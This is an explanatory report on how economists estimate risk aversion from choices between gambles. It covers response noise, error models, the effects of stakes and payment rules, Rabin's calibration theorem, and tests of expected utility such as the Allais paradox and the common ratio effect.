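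In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked people the same questions three times, with other questions in between. Ninety percent of the subjects changed their answer to at least one repeated question, almost entirely on "hard" pairs, where neither option was clearly better. Even when the three repetitions came one after another and subjects knew this in advance, 71% changed their answers. Most of them said afterwards that they had done so deliberately, often to hedge. Response noise therefore isn't always a mistake, but it makes r just as hard to estimate.

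The design of the lists also affects how often people switch back. Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, analysed the choices of 1,224 Canadian students in their last year of high school. Each student filled in three ten-row lists like Holt and Laury's and five shorter lists, which the experimenters had made by splitting menus like Eckel and Grossman's into pairs. Almost 90% of the students never switched back on the ten-row lists, but two thirds did so at least once on the short ones.

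This casts doubt on the common view that menus are the easier task. Holt and Laury's ten-row list begins and ends with easy questions, and option B clearly improves from row to row. The short lists have neither feature. IZA World of Labor suggests that Holt and Laury's list may produce more errors because it requires a better grasp of probabilities. Even chances may be easy to understand, but choosing between two similar gambles on even chances can still be hard.

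### Giving each choice a probability

Since no fixed r can account for contradictory answers, researchers use models that predict how likely each answer is. In the most common one, the logit model, the probability that a person takes option B is

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ × [EU(B) − EU(A)]))

where e is about 2.718 and EU is expected utility. When the options are equally good, the probability is one half, and it rises towards 1 as B's advantage grows. The parameter λ measures how precisely the person follows her preference. At λ = 0 she flips a coin every time, and at a very high λ she almost never picks the worse option.

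The next step is to ask which values of r and λ make the person's actual answers most probable. If Pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the option she took in pair i, and her errors in different pairs are independent, then the probability of all her answers together is

L(r, λ) = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ

This is the likelihood, and the estimates are the values of r and λ that make it as large as possible.

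Suppose a person takes A in the fifth and sixth rows of Holt and Laury's list and B in the seventh, and set λ at 5 to keep things simple. If her r is 0.5, the model gives these answers probabilities of 0.88, 0.62 and 0.73. If her r is 0, the probabilities are 0.29, 0.07 and 0.99. The likelihoods are

r = 0.5: 0.88 × 0.62 × 0.73 ≈ 0.40
r = 0: 0.29 × 0.07 × 0.99 ≈ 0.02

so her answers are about twenty times as probable under square-root utility as under risk neutrality. The likelihood is highest when r is just under 0.6, which lies inside the range of 0.41 to 0.68 from the table.

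Now suppose that she took B in the fifth row, A in the sixth and B in the seventh. No r fits all three answers exactly, but the model still gives a best estimate of about 0.26, with a likelihood of 0.09. Someone who flipped a coin in every row would give the same three answers with a probability of 0.125, so coin flipping explains them slightly better than an r of 0.26 with this λ. Three answers are too few to distinguish a cautious person whose choices are a little noisy from someone who isn't paying attention.

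Researchers can use simulation to find out how many answers they need. In a method called parameter recovery, they invent a person with known parameters, generate her choices from the model, and check whether the estimates are close to the original values. For a person with an r of 0.5 and a λ of 5, the calculation can be done by hand. Her r implies six safe choices on the ten-row list, but she makes exactly six only about 48% of the time, five about 29% of the time, and seven about 18%. One pass through the list therefore puts her in the wrong range more often than not, though rarely by more than one row.

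The same probabilities can fix the weakness of adaptive designs. Suppose a researcher first thinks a person's r is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5. If the person takes A in the sixth row, the probability that her r is 0.5 rises from 50% to about 90%, because she would take A there 62% of the time if her r were 0.5 and only 7% of the time if it were 0. The probability stays below 100%, so a later answer can still correct a slip. The second row would have been a poor question, since she would take A at least 98% of the time in either case. A computer can run this calculation for many values of r and many possible pairs, then choose the pair that is likely to narrow down r the most.

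All of this assumes that the chance of a surprising answer depends on the gap in expected utility. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, that gap did not predict well which answers people changed, and the pairs people found hard were not always those whose options were closest in value.

### Errors in utility or changes in preference

The logit model treats a person's r as fixed and adds random errors to the utility of each option. In a random preference model, r itself varies. Each time a person faces a pair, she draws an r from a range around her usual value and chooses the better option for that r, without error. The two models can make opposite predictions.

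*Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester 2015; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2018) demonstrates this with a choice between $5 for sure and a gamble with a 10% chance of $60 and a 90% chance of $1. The gamble has an expected value of $6.90, and people prefer it if their r is below about 0.19. A more risk-averse person should take it less often. The table shows how often each model predicts she will take it, with λ set at 1 and a comparable spread in the random preference model.

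| r | Errors added to utility | Preferences that vary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 55% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 36% |
| 2 | 33% | 14% |
| 3 | 39% | 6% |

With added errors, the predicted share falls until r reaches about 0.75 and then begins to rise. Someone with an r of 3 would take the gamble almost twice as often as someone with an r of 0.75, even though a higher r is supposed to mean more risk aversion. This happens because a strongly curved utility function is almost flat over larger amounts of money. At an r of 3, the difference in expected utility between the gamble and the $5 is only 0.43, compared with 1.27 at an r of 0.75. The errors stay the same size, so they determine more of the choices, and at a very high r the person would choose each option about half the time.

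Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this happens for every pair in which one gamble is riskier than the other, as long as the errors are independent and the utility function is this one or another common one. This makes estimation harder because the same rate of risky choices can fit two very different values of r. It also puts a ceiling on the level of risk aversion that the model can estimate. The random preference model has neither problem, since a higher r always makes people less likely to choose the riskier option.

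The two models give different estimates on real data, though the difference is modest for most people. Apesteguia and Ballester fitted both models to choices by 253 people in an earlier experiment. The estimate of r was 0.66 with added errors and 0.75 with varying preferences. The gap was wider among the most risk-averse subjects, at 1.46 compared with 1.87.

A random-preference model can't explain why some people take $2.00 over $3.85 in the last row of Holt and Laury's list, because no value of r makes $2.00 the better choice. Researchers usually fix this by adding a small probability that the person answers at random, which they call a tremble.

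### When noise looks like a preference

Response noise makes estimates less precise and also biases them in a direction that depends on the design, so averaging over many people doesn't remove the error. Someone who flips a coin in every row of the ten-row list makes five safe choices on average, which is classed as slightly risk averse in the table. Someone who picks at random from the six-gamble menu has a five in six chance of looking risk averse, and half of the gambles imply an r above 0.71.

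Most people are only partly inattentive, so their results move part of the way towards those of a coin flipper. Suppose a person pays attention 60% of the time and flips a coin otherwise. On a list where her preferences call for seven safe choices out of ten, she makes 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.2 on average and looks less risk averse than she is. On another list, where the same preferences call for only two, she averages 3.2 and looks more risk averse than she is.

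This probably explains a long-running disagreement about intelligence and risk. Some studies had found that people with higher cognitive ability are less risk averse, and others the reverse. Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, combined 62 results from 30 studies and found no credible link between ability and risk aversion. They did find that people with lower ability make more errors, and that the apparent link depends on how errors bias each task's measure of risk aversion. In a task where random choices are scored as risk seeking, people with lower ability seem to like risk, and in a task with the opposite bias they seem to avoid it.

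The same caution applies to any comparison between groups that may differ in how carefully they answer, such as tired and rested people. A smaller experiment provides similar evidence. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, had 97 economics students in Bari make risky choices before and after 24 practice rounds with dice. Students who made mistakes recording their practice results on price lists were more likely to become more risk averse afterwards, but there was no such pattern for menus.

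Belzil and Jagelka tried to measure the size of the bias. In their model, the probability that a student takes the riskier option is

P(risky) = E × P(prefers risky) + (1 − E) × ½

where E is the probability that she puts in enough effort to choose according to her preference. The preference itself varies as in a random preference model. E can differ from pair to pair, depending on how complex the task is, how much is at stake and how many questions she has already answered. A student who definitely prefers the riskier option but has an E of 0.6 takes it 80% of the time.

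On the ten-row lists, the median student put in enough effort almost every time, and her estimated r was 0.68 whether or not the model allowed for inattention. On the short lists, her E was only about 0.6, and ignoring inattention raised her estimated r by about 50%, from 0.60 to 0.91. The estimate rose because many students preferred the riskier option in most of their choices, so a coin flip was more likely to add a safe choice than to remove one.

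The 50% comes from comparing two models, since nobody can observe a student's real r. But there are good reasons to believe the correction. It brings the two kinds of list much closer together, from 0.68 and 0.91 to 0.68 and 0.60. Belzil and Jagelka also used their estimates to predict five choices from six-gamble menus, which they had left out of the estimation. Correcting those choices for inattention roughly doubled the share of the variation that a student's estimated r could explain, though that share was still only 17% to 27% for any one menu. Students with higher estimated effort also did better on a separate numeracy test, even after accounting for how they rated their own skills.

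Allowing for inattention also made the choice between error models matter much less in practice. Models with added errors and models with varying preferences then gave nearly the same distribution of r, because little noise remained for either to explain. The median student's preferences hardly varied.

### Three explanations for five safe choices

Belzil and Jagelka's model assumes expected utility, so it does not allow for probability weighting. If some students did weight probabilities, the effect would have shown up in the estimates of r, effort, or how much preferences vary. Most studies that report an r from a price list make the same assumption, which is hard to check with only a few choices.

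Consider a person who makes five safe choices on Holt and Laury's list. She may have an r of about 0.3 and follow expected utility theory. Alternatively, she may value every dollar equally and weight probabilities like the median subject in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. The difference between the higher and lower payoff is $0.40 for option A and $3.75 for option B. If w is the weight she gives to the higher payoff, she therefore prefers B when

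$0.10 + $3.75 × w > $1.60 + $0.40 × w

which requires a w above about 0.45. A 50% chance has a weight of about 0.42 for her and a 60% chance about 0.47, so she switches in the sixth row, after exactly five safe choices. Or she may have flipped a coin in every row, since that also gives five safe choices on average.

A list of ten rows that all use the same four payoffs can't separate the first two explanations, an r of 0.3 and probability weighting, and neither can a menu with only even chances. Adding one pair with a long shot, like the 5% chance of $100 discussed earlier, can help a good deal. Given a choice between that gamble and $8 for sure, she takes the $8 if she has an r of 0.3 and the gamble if she weights probabilities. If she chooses by flipping a coin, she takes each option half the time, so the researcher has to ask more than once to detect it.

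People can do all three things at once, and each can partly hide the others. For example, a strong taste for long shots and a few careless answers look much the same in a handful of choices. To tell them apart, researchers need pairs of gambles that vary the payoffs and the probabilities independently, and they need to repeat some of those pairs. Even that may not be enough for every individual. Orme and Hey collected 200 answers from each subject and concluded that, for many subjects, they could not establish that several of the more general theories were better than expected utility.

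## Do the stakes and the method of payment change what people choose?

Every estimate of r assumes that people's answers match what they would do with real money, but the choices are often hypothetical. Kahneman and Tversky built prospect theory largely on imagined choices, often between sums too large to pay out. They defended this by assuming that "people often know how they would behave in actual situations of choice". Most experimental economists disagree. Gneezy (2026), in *Experimental methods: Revisiting the commandments of experimental economics*, reports that the field's flagship journal only considers experiments with incentives.

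### Real and imaginary money

Holt and Laury tested the assumption with their ten-row list. Subjects first filled it in for the small real payoffs described earlier. Most then filled in a version with imaginary payoffs 20 times as large, so that option A paid $40 or $32 and option B paid $77 or $2. They then filled in the same large list for real money, and finally the small list again. Two smaller groups faced payoffs 50 and 90 times the original. At 90 times, option B paid $346.50 or $9. Before the large real list, subjects were required to give up what they had won on the first one, so that earlier winnings would not affect their choices, and all of them agreed. The table shows the average number of safe choices.

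| Scale of large payoffs | Small, real (first) | Large, imaginary | Large, real | Small, real (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 5.2 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| 50 times | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| 90 times | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 5.5 |

People made about two more safe choices on average when real payoffs were multiplied by 90, but the same increase in imaginary payoffs made no difference. With real money, this raised the average subject's r from between 0.15 and 0.41 to between 0.68 and 0.97. Six of the 18 people at the highest scale chose option A in each of the first nine rows, which avoided any chance of getting only $9. Of the 93 people who filled in both the real and imaginary lists at 20 times the original payoffs, 44 were more cautious with real money, 42 were equally cautious and 7 were less cautious.

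Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005) pointed out that everyone who faced the large real payoffs in this design had already filled in the list at least once, so experience with the task could have caused some of the change. In their own experiment, 123 students filled in the list with small payoffs and then with payoffs ten times as large, while 55 others saw only the larger payoffs. The average r was 0.37 with the small payoffs. With the larger payoffs, it was 0.74 for students who had done the small-payoff list first and 0.57 for those who had not. The larger payoffs therefore accounted for a little over half of the apparent increase in r.

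Holt and Laury responded with a new experiment in which each student filled in only one list, with 36 to 48 students in each group. The average number of safe choices rose from 5.7 at the small scale to 6.7 at 20 times that scale with real money, but only from 5.6 to 5.7 with imaginary money. Larger real stakes therefore seem to make people more cautious, even without any effect of order.

The new experiment also suggests that payment hardly matters when only a few dollars are at stake, since the averages were 5.7 and 5.6. In a 2021 experiment, Pablo Brañas-Garza and colleagues likewise found statistical evidence that people make about the same number of safe choices on Holt and Laury's list with and without payment (cited in Fitzgerald, 2026, *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*).

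Fitzgerald argues that such results do not justify economists' ceasing to pay participants. Most experiments today aim to measure a difference, such as the effect of a treatment or a gap between two groups, and that difference can change even when the average does not. Suppose real money leads students to make one more safe choice and doctors to make one fewer. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the average stays the same, but the gap between the groups changes by two. Fitzgerald criticises a study that compared doctors' and students' imagined choices and partly justified this method by citing the 2021 result.

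### Several months' income

The strongest evidence on very large stakes comes from Kenya. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, recruited 955 students in Nairobi and used two pairs of gambles. In the large version of the first pair, a student could have 10,000 shillings (about $80) for sure, or a gamble with an 89% chance of 10,000, a 10% chance of 50,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second pair offered an 11% chance of 10,000 or a 10% chance of 50,000. The top prize was worth four or five months' income to a typical participant. The small version divided every amount by 100. This is how many students chose the safer option:

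| Stakes | Pair with a sure amount | Pair without one |
|---|---|---|
| Small, imaginary | 27.5% | 10.6% |
| Small, real | 14.8% | 5.1% |
| Large, imaginary | 47.8% | 17.0% |
| Large, real | 56.0% | 31.8% |

The students were again more cautious when the real stakes were larger. Unlike in Holt and Laury's experiments, they were also more cautious when the imaginary stakes were larger. One possible reason is that the sums were larger relative to the students' incomes, and so harder to treat as just numbers. The students also seem to have taken the imaginary questions seriously. At large stakes, the median student spent 136 seconds on the first imaginary decision and 137 on the real one.

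For researchers who can't afford large stakes, the result suggests that asking about large imaginary sums is better than paying out small ones, because in both pairs those answers were closer to what people did with large real sums. But students underestimated how cautious they would be with large real sums, most clearly in the second pair. With small sums, they were instead bolder with real money than with imaginary money.

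### Paying for one answer out of many

Each student in Nairobi who played for real money made only one choice, so no other choice could influence it. But this also meant Gneezy and colleagues could not check whether any of these students contradicted themselves. With a price list or a series of separate pairs, each person gives several answers, and the experimenter has to decide which to pay for.

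Paying people for every choice changes the problem. An Ohio State University overview of its economists' research gives the example of someone who repeatedly chooses between a safe treasury bill and a risky stock. She may take the stock every time even if she hates risk, because a portfolio of many stocks can be fairly safe. The same is true of the $100 coin toss from the start of this report. Someone who chooses once between the toss and a sure $45 has a 50% chance of getting nothing if she gambles. If she makes the choice 20 times and is paid every time, always gambling brings in $1,000 on average, compared with a sure $900, and she has only about a one in four chance of ending up with less than $900. A very cautious person might reasonably gamble every time, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that she likes risk.

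Experimenters usually ask all the questions and then pay for one drawn at random, so winnings don't accumulate and any answer might determine the payment. A drawback is that each answer matters less. In a session with 20 questions, a careless answer costs the subject on average a twentieth of what it would if that question were the only one.

In 1986 Charles Holt raised a deeper objection. Suppose a session has 20 questions, one of which is drawn at random for payment, and one question offers $30 for sure or an 80% chance of $40. Taking the $30 gives the subject a 5% chance of $30, and taking the gamble gives her a 4% chance of $40. The other 95% of the time, a different question is paid and this choice makes no difference. If she obeys the independence axiom and would take the $30 on its own, she will also take it here. But many people violate that axiom. Someone who likes the $30 because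 it is certain may not care much for a 5% chance of it, and may pick the gamble instead. Her answer would then misrepresent which of the two she prefers on their own. This is a particular problem for researchers who use such questions to test whether people violate the axiom.

The usual reply is to assume isolation, which means that people consider each question as if it were the only one. This is plausible, since few people would work out the probabilities for a whole session. Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested it in 1991 by comparing people who answered a question on its own with people who answered it as one of several. The answers did not fit Holt's account, in which people treat the whole session as one large gamble. In 1998 Robin Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden reported three more experiments and found no significant difference between single-question and multi-question sessions.

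Cox, Sadiraj and Schmidt (2014), in *Paradoxes and mechanisms for choice under risk*, came to the opposite conclusion. They gave people the same decisions under nine payment rules and found large differences in how risk averse people appeared, which they called "a clear violation of isolation". They also warn that the other questions in a session can influence an answer even when the payment rule is sound in theory.

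These results are compatible, because people can fail to isolate questions without doing what Holt described. Seeing one pair may change how people judge the next. Gneezy describes an experiment by Gary Charness and colleagues in which some people filled in the whole ten-row list and others answered only one of its rows. Women were clearly more risk averse than men among those who answered one row, but not among those who filled in the list. Gneezy attributes this to the list confusing people. Whatever the reason, the other rows changed the result. Alexander Brown and Paul Healy have also found that it matters whether people see the rows together or separately.

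### What the payment rule requires

Healy, Azrieli and Chambers show in *Incentives in Experiments* that paying for one random question is justified if people never choose a dominated gamble. In this setting, the condition means that if a person replaces her answer to one question with an option she likes better, and leaves her other answers alone, she also likes the session as a whole better. She then does best by answering every question truthfully, because a false answer can only make the session worse. They also prove that if researchers assume only this condition, paying for one random question is essentially the only rule that gives people a reason to answer truthfully. Paying for every answer needs a different assumption, which rules out cases like the portfolio of stocks, where options are worth more together than separately.

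The proof is consistent with Holt's objection, because the woman in the example violates the condition. She prefers the $30 to the gamble when that is her only choice, but thinks that swapping the gamble for the $30 would make her session worse. People who see the session as one large gamble meet the condition only if they obey the independence axiom, but people who consider each question separately can meet it even if their individual choices violate the axiom. The payment rule therefore doesn't require expected utility theory to be true, but it does require something close to isolation.

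### The trouble with losses

Many real risks can leave people worse off, but an ethics committee is unlikely to let an experimenter send students home with less money than they brought. Experimenters at Stanford came close in the 1950s, when they made students who lost their $2 do stapling work without pay. Gneezy mentions the study of losses as one reason to accept hypothetical stakes.

The main alternative is to give people money at the start and let them lose some of it. Suppose a subject receives $20 and must then choose between losing $10 for sure and an even chance of losing $20 or nothing. If she already thinks of the $20 as hers, this is a choice between losses. If she thinks only about what she will take home, it is a choice between a sure gain of $10 and an even chance of gaining $20 or nothing.

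In prospect theory, the difference can reverse her choice. With Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, a 50% chance has a weight of about 0.42 for gains and 0.45 for losses, and the exponent is 0.88 for both. For gains, the comparison is

sure $10: 10^0.88 ≈ 7.6
gamble: 0.42 × 20^0.88 ≈ 5.9

so she takes the sure amount. For losses, the sure loss still comes to 7.6 and the gamble to about 6.3, but now the smaller number is better, so she gambles. (The extra weight that people give to losses multiplies both numbers and cancels out.) If she takes the sure option, the researcher can't tell whether she dislikes gambling with losses or never saw them as losses.

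Some experimenters hand over the money days or weeks in advance, so that people have time to get used to owning it. Using real money may also matter less for losses than for gains. Nathalie Etchart-Vincent and Olivier l'Haridon compared several payment schemes in 2011 and found that the scheme affected choices between gains but not between losses.

### How a small refusal becomes an absurd one

Holt and Laury's subjects were cautious with a few dollars and more cautious with a few hundred. Matthew Rabin's theorem, discussed earlier, explains why a utility function fitted to such choices can badly mispredict how people will handle their savings.

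Suppose a woman maximises the expected utility of her total wealth, and each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. Suppose also that, however rich or poor she is, she would refuse a bet with equal chances of losing $100 and gaining $110. Let U be the utility she would lose by losing $100 now.

The first step is to limit how much she can gain. Because she refuses the bet, an extra $110 adds at most U. If she were $110 richer she would refuse the bet again, so the next $110 adds at most as much as the $100 just below it. That $100 is the top part of the first $110, where dollars are worth least to her, so it is worth at most 10/11 of the whole. The second $110 therefore adds at most 10/11 of U, the third at most 10/11 of that, and so on. Even an infinite fortune adds no more than

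U × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11U

The second step is to work out what she loses. Losing $100 costs her U, and losing a second $100 costs at least as much. To find the cost of the third, imagine that she is already $200 poorer and refuses the bet there. Losing another $100 must then hurt at least as much as gaining $110 would help. Those $110 would restore the second $100 she lost, which is worth at least U, and $10 of the first, worth at least a tenth of U. So the third $100 costs at least 1.1U, and the fourth at least as much as the third. Repeating the argument adds another 10% for every further $200, and losing $1,000 costs at least

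2U × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴) ≈ 12.2U

Since 12.2U is more than 11U, she must refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount at all.

The assumption that she would refuse the bet at every level of wealth is strong, but relaxing it doesn't change the conclusion much. If she would stop refusing once she was $10,000 richer than she is now, the same steps imply that she would still refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $700,000.

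### Gains and losses instead of wealth

One response is to accept the theorem and conclude that people who maximise the expected utility of wealth should be almost risk neutral about small bets. That may be good advice, but two thirds of Holt and Laury's subjects were risk averse with less than $4 at stake.

The more common response is that people attach utility to gains and losses, not to their total wealth. Rabin's argument assumes that the woman has a single utility curve over total wealth, so her refusal at each level of wealth reveals a different part of the curve. If she instead measures every bet from her current wealth, each refusal shows only that losing $100 bothers her more than gaining $110 pleases her. Prospect theory can explain these refusals without absurd results. In Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. Someone with those preferences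 refuses to risk $100 for $110, but accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining more than about $2,700.

Holt and Laury's experiment provides some evidence that utility doesn't depend on total wealth. If it did, people who had just won a large prize might become less cautious. Of the subjects who won $77, 21 made the same number of safe choices on the final low-stakes list as on the first, 11 made more and 14 made fewer. Holt and Laury knew of no experimental evidence that wealth affects attitudes to risk in the way the wealth-based theory assumes. However, this is a weak test, because $77 is a tiny share of most people's lifetime wealth.

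### How far small gambles can be stretched

Measuring utility from gains doesn't make it safe to extrapolate from small stakes to large ones. Holt and Laury tried a function in which a given bet in dollars is equally unattractive at every payoff level. When they set its curvature to produce five safe choices at the small scale, it predicted nine at 20 times that scale, but the actual average was 6.0. The power function errs in the other direction by predicting no change.

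Holt and Laury combined the two functions into a hybrid that fits their data well from a few dollars to a few hundred. With their estimates, it implies that an even chance of $346.50 or nothing is worth about $60 to the average subject, which is cautious but believable. For an even chance of $10,000 or nothing, it implies a value of about $77, and replacing the $10,000 with a million dollars barely changes the answer. Holt and Laury did not offer the function as a guide to such large sums, and the problem does not show up in its fit to smaller ones.

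An r from a price list with payoffs of a few dollars therefore probably understates how cautious people are with a few hundred, and is a poor basis for predicting how they will invest a pension. If small-stakes caution comes partly from noisy perception of the numbers, as some researchers think, there is even less reason to expect it to carry over to larger stakes. To learn about large risks, researchers have to ask about large sums, and the results from Nairobi suggest this is worth doing even when the payoffs are hypothetical.

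## How do pairs of gambles test expected utility theory?

A single choice between gambles almost never refutes expected utility theory, because some utility function that the theory allows usually makes the chosen option the better one. There are exceptions, such as choosing $2.00 over $3.85 in the last row of Holt and Laury's list, but people who make such choices mostly aren't paying attention. A serious test needs at least two pairs of gambles, linked so that for anyone who obeys the axioms, the choice in one pair determines the choice in the other.

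### The independence axiom

These tests usually rely on the independence axiom. Under this axiom, a person who prefers gamble X to gamble Y must also prefer a mixture of X and a third gamble Z to a mixture of Y and Z in the same proportions.

Anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies this. If p is the probability of getting X or Y rather than Z, the difference in expected utility between the two mixtures is

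[p·EU(X) + (1 − p)·EU(Z)] − [p·EU(Y) + (1 − p)·EU(Z)] = p × [EU(X) − EU(Y)]

Z cancels out. Mixing makes the difference smaller but can't change its sign, so it can't reverse her preference.

### Allais's problem

Maurice Allais, the French critic of the early utility experiments, published the best-known test in 1953 as a thought experiment. In the first pair, a person chooses between 100 million francs for sure (A) and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing (B). In the second, the choice is between an 11% chance of 100 million (C) and a 10% chance of 500 million (D). Many people choose A in the first pair and D in the second.

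Set the utility of nothing at 0 and that of 100 million at 1, and let v be the utility of 500 million. Then

A over B requires 1 > 0.10v + 0.89, so v < 1.1
D over C requires 0.10v > 0.11, so v > 1.1

No utility function satisfies both conditions. Choosing B and C is also inconsistent with expected utility theory. Choosing A and C is consistent with any v below 1.1, and choosing B and D is consistent with any v above 1.1.

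Leonard Savage showed where the axiom comes in by describing the options as draws from 100 numbered tickets. In millions of francs, they pay:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

The two pairs are identical except for the last column. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option she takes, so they give her no reason to prefer one to the other. In the notation above, p is 0.11, and Z is 100 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. The common consequence effect is a shift from the safer option to the riskier one when only this shared prize changes.

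### The common ratio effect

Allais also devised a simpler test, in which there is no Z in the first pair and Z is nothing in the second. The most often cited version comes from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory. They asked 95 people to imagine choosing between 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000. At the time, 3,000 pounds was about a month's income for a family. Then they divided both probabilities by four, which gave a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000.

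If the utility of nothing is 0 and that of 4,000 is 1, people who prefer a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000 value 3,000 at more than 0.8. People who prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000 value 3,000 at less than 0.8, because 0.20 > 0.25·u(3,000). Making both choices therefore violates expected utility theory. In the first pair, 80% of people took the sure 3,000, and in the second, 65% took the 20% chance of 4,000. Those shares add up to 145%, so at least 45% of respondents made both choices. This shift towards the riskier option when both probabilities fall by the same factor is called the common ratio effect.

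The effect also occurs when neither option is certain. In another of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, 86% of respondents preferred a 90% chance of 3,000 to a 45% chance of 6,000, but 73% preferred a 0.1% chance of 6,000 to a 0.2% chance of 3,000. They attributed both effects to probability weighting.

### When the effects appear, vanish and reverse

For years, the evidence for Allais's pattern came from choices between large hypothetical prizes. In the 1990s, experiments with small real prizes found the pattern much less often, and some found the opposite pattern. To find out why, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) pooled 81 experiments from 29 studies in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, and concluded that the paradox is "a fragile empirical finding".

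Some of the experiments they collected are close to controlled comparisons. John Conlisk (1989) gave one group Allais's problem with prizes of one and five million dollars, gave another group the same problem broken into three steps, and ran a small pilot with real money. Fan (2002) kept the top prize at a few dollars and varied the middle one. Chris Starmer (1992) changed the probabilities. The table shows how people answered the two pairs.

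| Experiment | Consistent with expected utility | Safe, then risky (Allais's pattern) | Risky, then safe (the reverse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, imaginary millions | 50% | 44% | 7% |
| Conlisk, imaginary millions in three steps | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| Conlisk, small real prizes | 90% | 4% | 6% |
| Fan, middle prize a fifth of the top prize | 89% | 4% | 7% |
| Fan, middle prize nine tenths of the top prize | 62% | 27% | 10% |
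| Starmer, risk split evenly | 64% | 9% | 27% |

The effect of the three-step format is hard to explain by a stable preference, because the final probabilities are the same. Across all the experiments, Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that stating plain probabilities, rather than stages or frequencies, raises the share of people who show Allais's pattern by about 13 percentage points.

Starmer's result depends on how the riskier option differs from the safer one. In Allais's problem, moving from A to B takes 11 percentage points from the middle prize and gives ten to the top prize and one to winning nothing. The second pair therefore offers an 11% chance of the middle prize or a 10% chance of the top one. These chances look nearly the same, so people may choose the larger prize. If the move instead takes 20 points and splits them evenly, the second pair offers a 20% chance of the middle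 prize or a 10% chance of the top one. Few people would overlook that difference, and the reverse pattern becomes the more common one.

Large payoffs in this literature are nearly always imaginary, so it is difficult to separate the effect of their size from the effect of their being imaginary. The Nairobi experiment described in the previous section varied both, using Allais's problem with payoffs in Kenyan shillings. Larger stakes widened the gap between the two pairs in the share of safe choices, from 17 to 31 percentage points with imaginary money and from 10 to 24 with real money. Using real money narrowed the gap by 7 points at both stake sizes.

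The common ratio effect is more robust, though not universal. A companion review, *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (2023), examined 143 experimental designs from 39 articles. It found the effect in 59% of the designs, no effect in 30% and the reverse in 10%.

### How noise can imitate a violation

Careless answers could explain the common ratio effect. When the probabilities are divided by four, so is the difference in expected utility. If response noise stays the same size, it will overturn more choices in the second pair than in the first. Researchers used to argue that carelessness couldn't explain these results, because they assumed it would make people stray from the theory equally in both directions.

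Suppose everyone has the same preferences, obeys expected utility theory and takes the sure 3,000 80% of the time. In the logit model from earlier, dividing the utility difference by four lowers the share who take the 25% chance of 3,000 to 59%. About 33% of people then choose safe and then risky, while 12% choose risky and then safe. This looks like a common ratio effect, even though nobody's preferences violate the theory.

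However, if people are all alike and the safer option has even a slightly higher expected utility, noise of this kind can't push the share choosing it below one half. Among Kahneman and Tversky's respondents, that share fell from 80% to 35%, whereas the noise would have lowered it only to 59%.

In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) therefore recommend counting a result as evidence against the theory only when the majority choice reverses. By this stricter test, 41% of the 143 designs show a common ratio effect and 7% show the reverse. They also question the assumption that noise stays the same size. If people's utility functions vary from moment to moment but people always choose according to their current one, dividing the probabilities by four doesn't change how often they choose each option. Any drop in the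 share of safe choices would then count against the theory.

The majority test is less reliable when people differ. In the following example, everyone obeys expected utility theory and makes equally noisy choices, but 60% modestly prefer the safer option and 40% very strongly prefer the riskier one.

| Group | Safer option, first pair | Safer option, second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Modest preference for safety (60%) | 95% | 68% |
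| Very strong preference for risk (40%) | 0% | 5% |
| Everyone | 57% | 43% |

The cautious people make many more errors in the second pair. The others make hardly any more, because their preference is still strong after being divided by four. The majority choice therefore switches from the safer option to the riskier one, although no individual's preference has changed.

*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2022) calculates how large a reversal such differences can produce, assuming only that each person chooses her preferred option at least half the time. If noise is always worse in the second pair, the share of safe choices can fall by at most half. Kahneman and Tversky's 80% could then fall no lower than 40%. They observed 35%, but with only 95 respondents, a gap of five points could easily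 be due to chance. If noise can also be worse in the first pair for some people, the lower limit drops to 30%, and the observed 35% is consistent with expected utility theory.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that a test this forgiving would almost never reject the theory. They simulated people who weight probabilities as prospect theory describes and therefore violate the independence axiom. The forgiving test detected the violation in 3 of 10,000 simulated experiments, while the majority test detected it in 9,727. So neither a result within the forgiving test's limits nor a result outside one half establishes whether people follow the theory.

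This argument applies less to Allais's own problem. The difference in expected utility between the two options is the same in both pairs, so with noise of equal size, the same share of people should choose the safer option in each pair.

### Asking for amounts instead of choices

McGranaghan and colleagues proposed to get around the noise by asking for valuations. For example, a person might state the sure amount she finds exactly as good as an 80% chance of $30. She then states the amount m for which a 40% chance of m is as good as a 32% chance of $30. Under expected utility theory, both answers satisfy

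u(m) = 0.8 × u($30)

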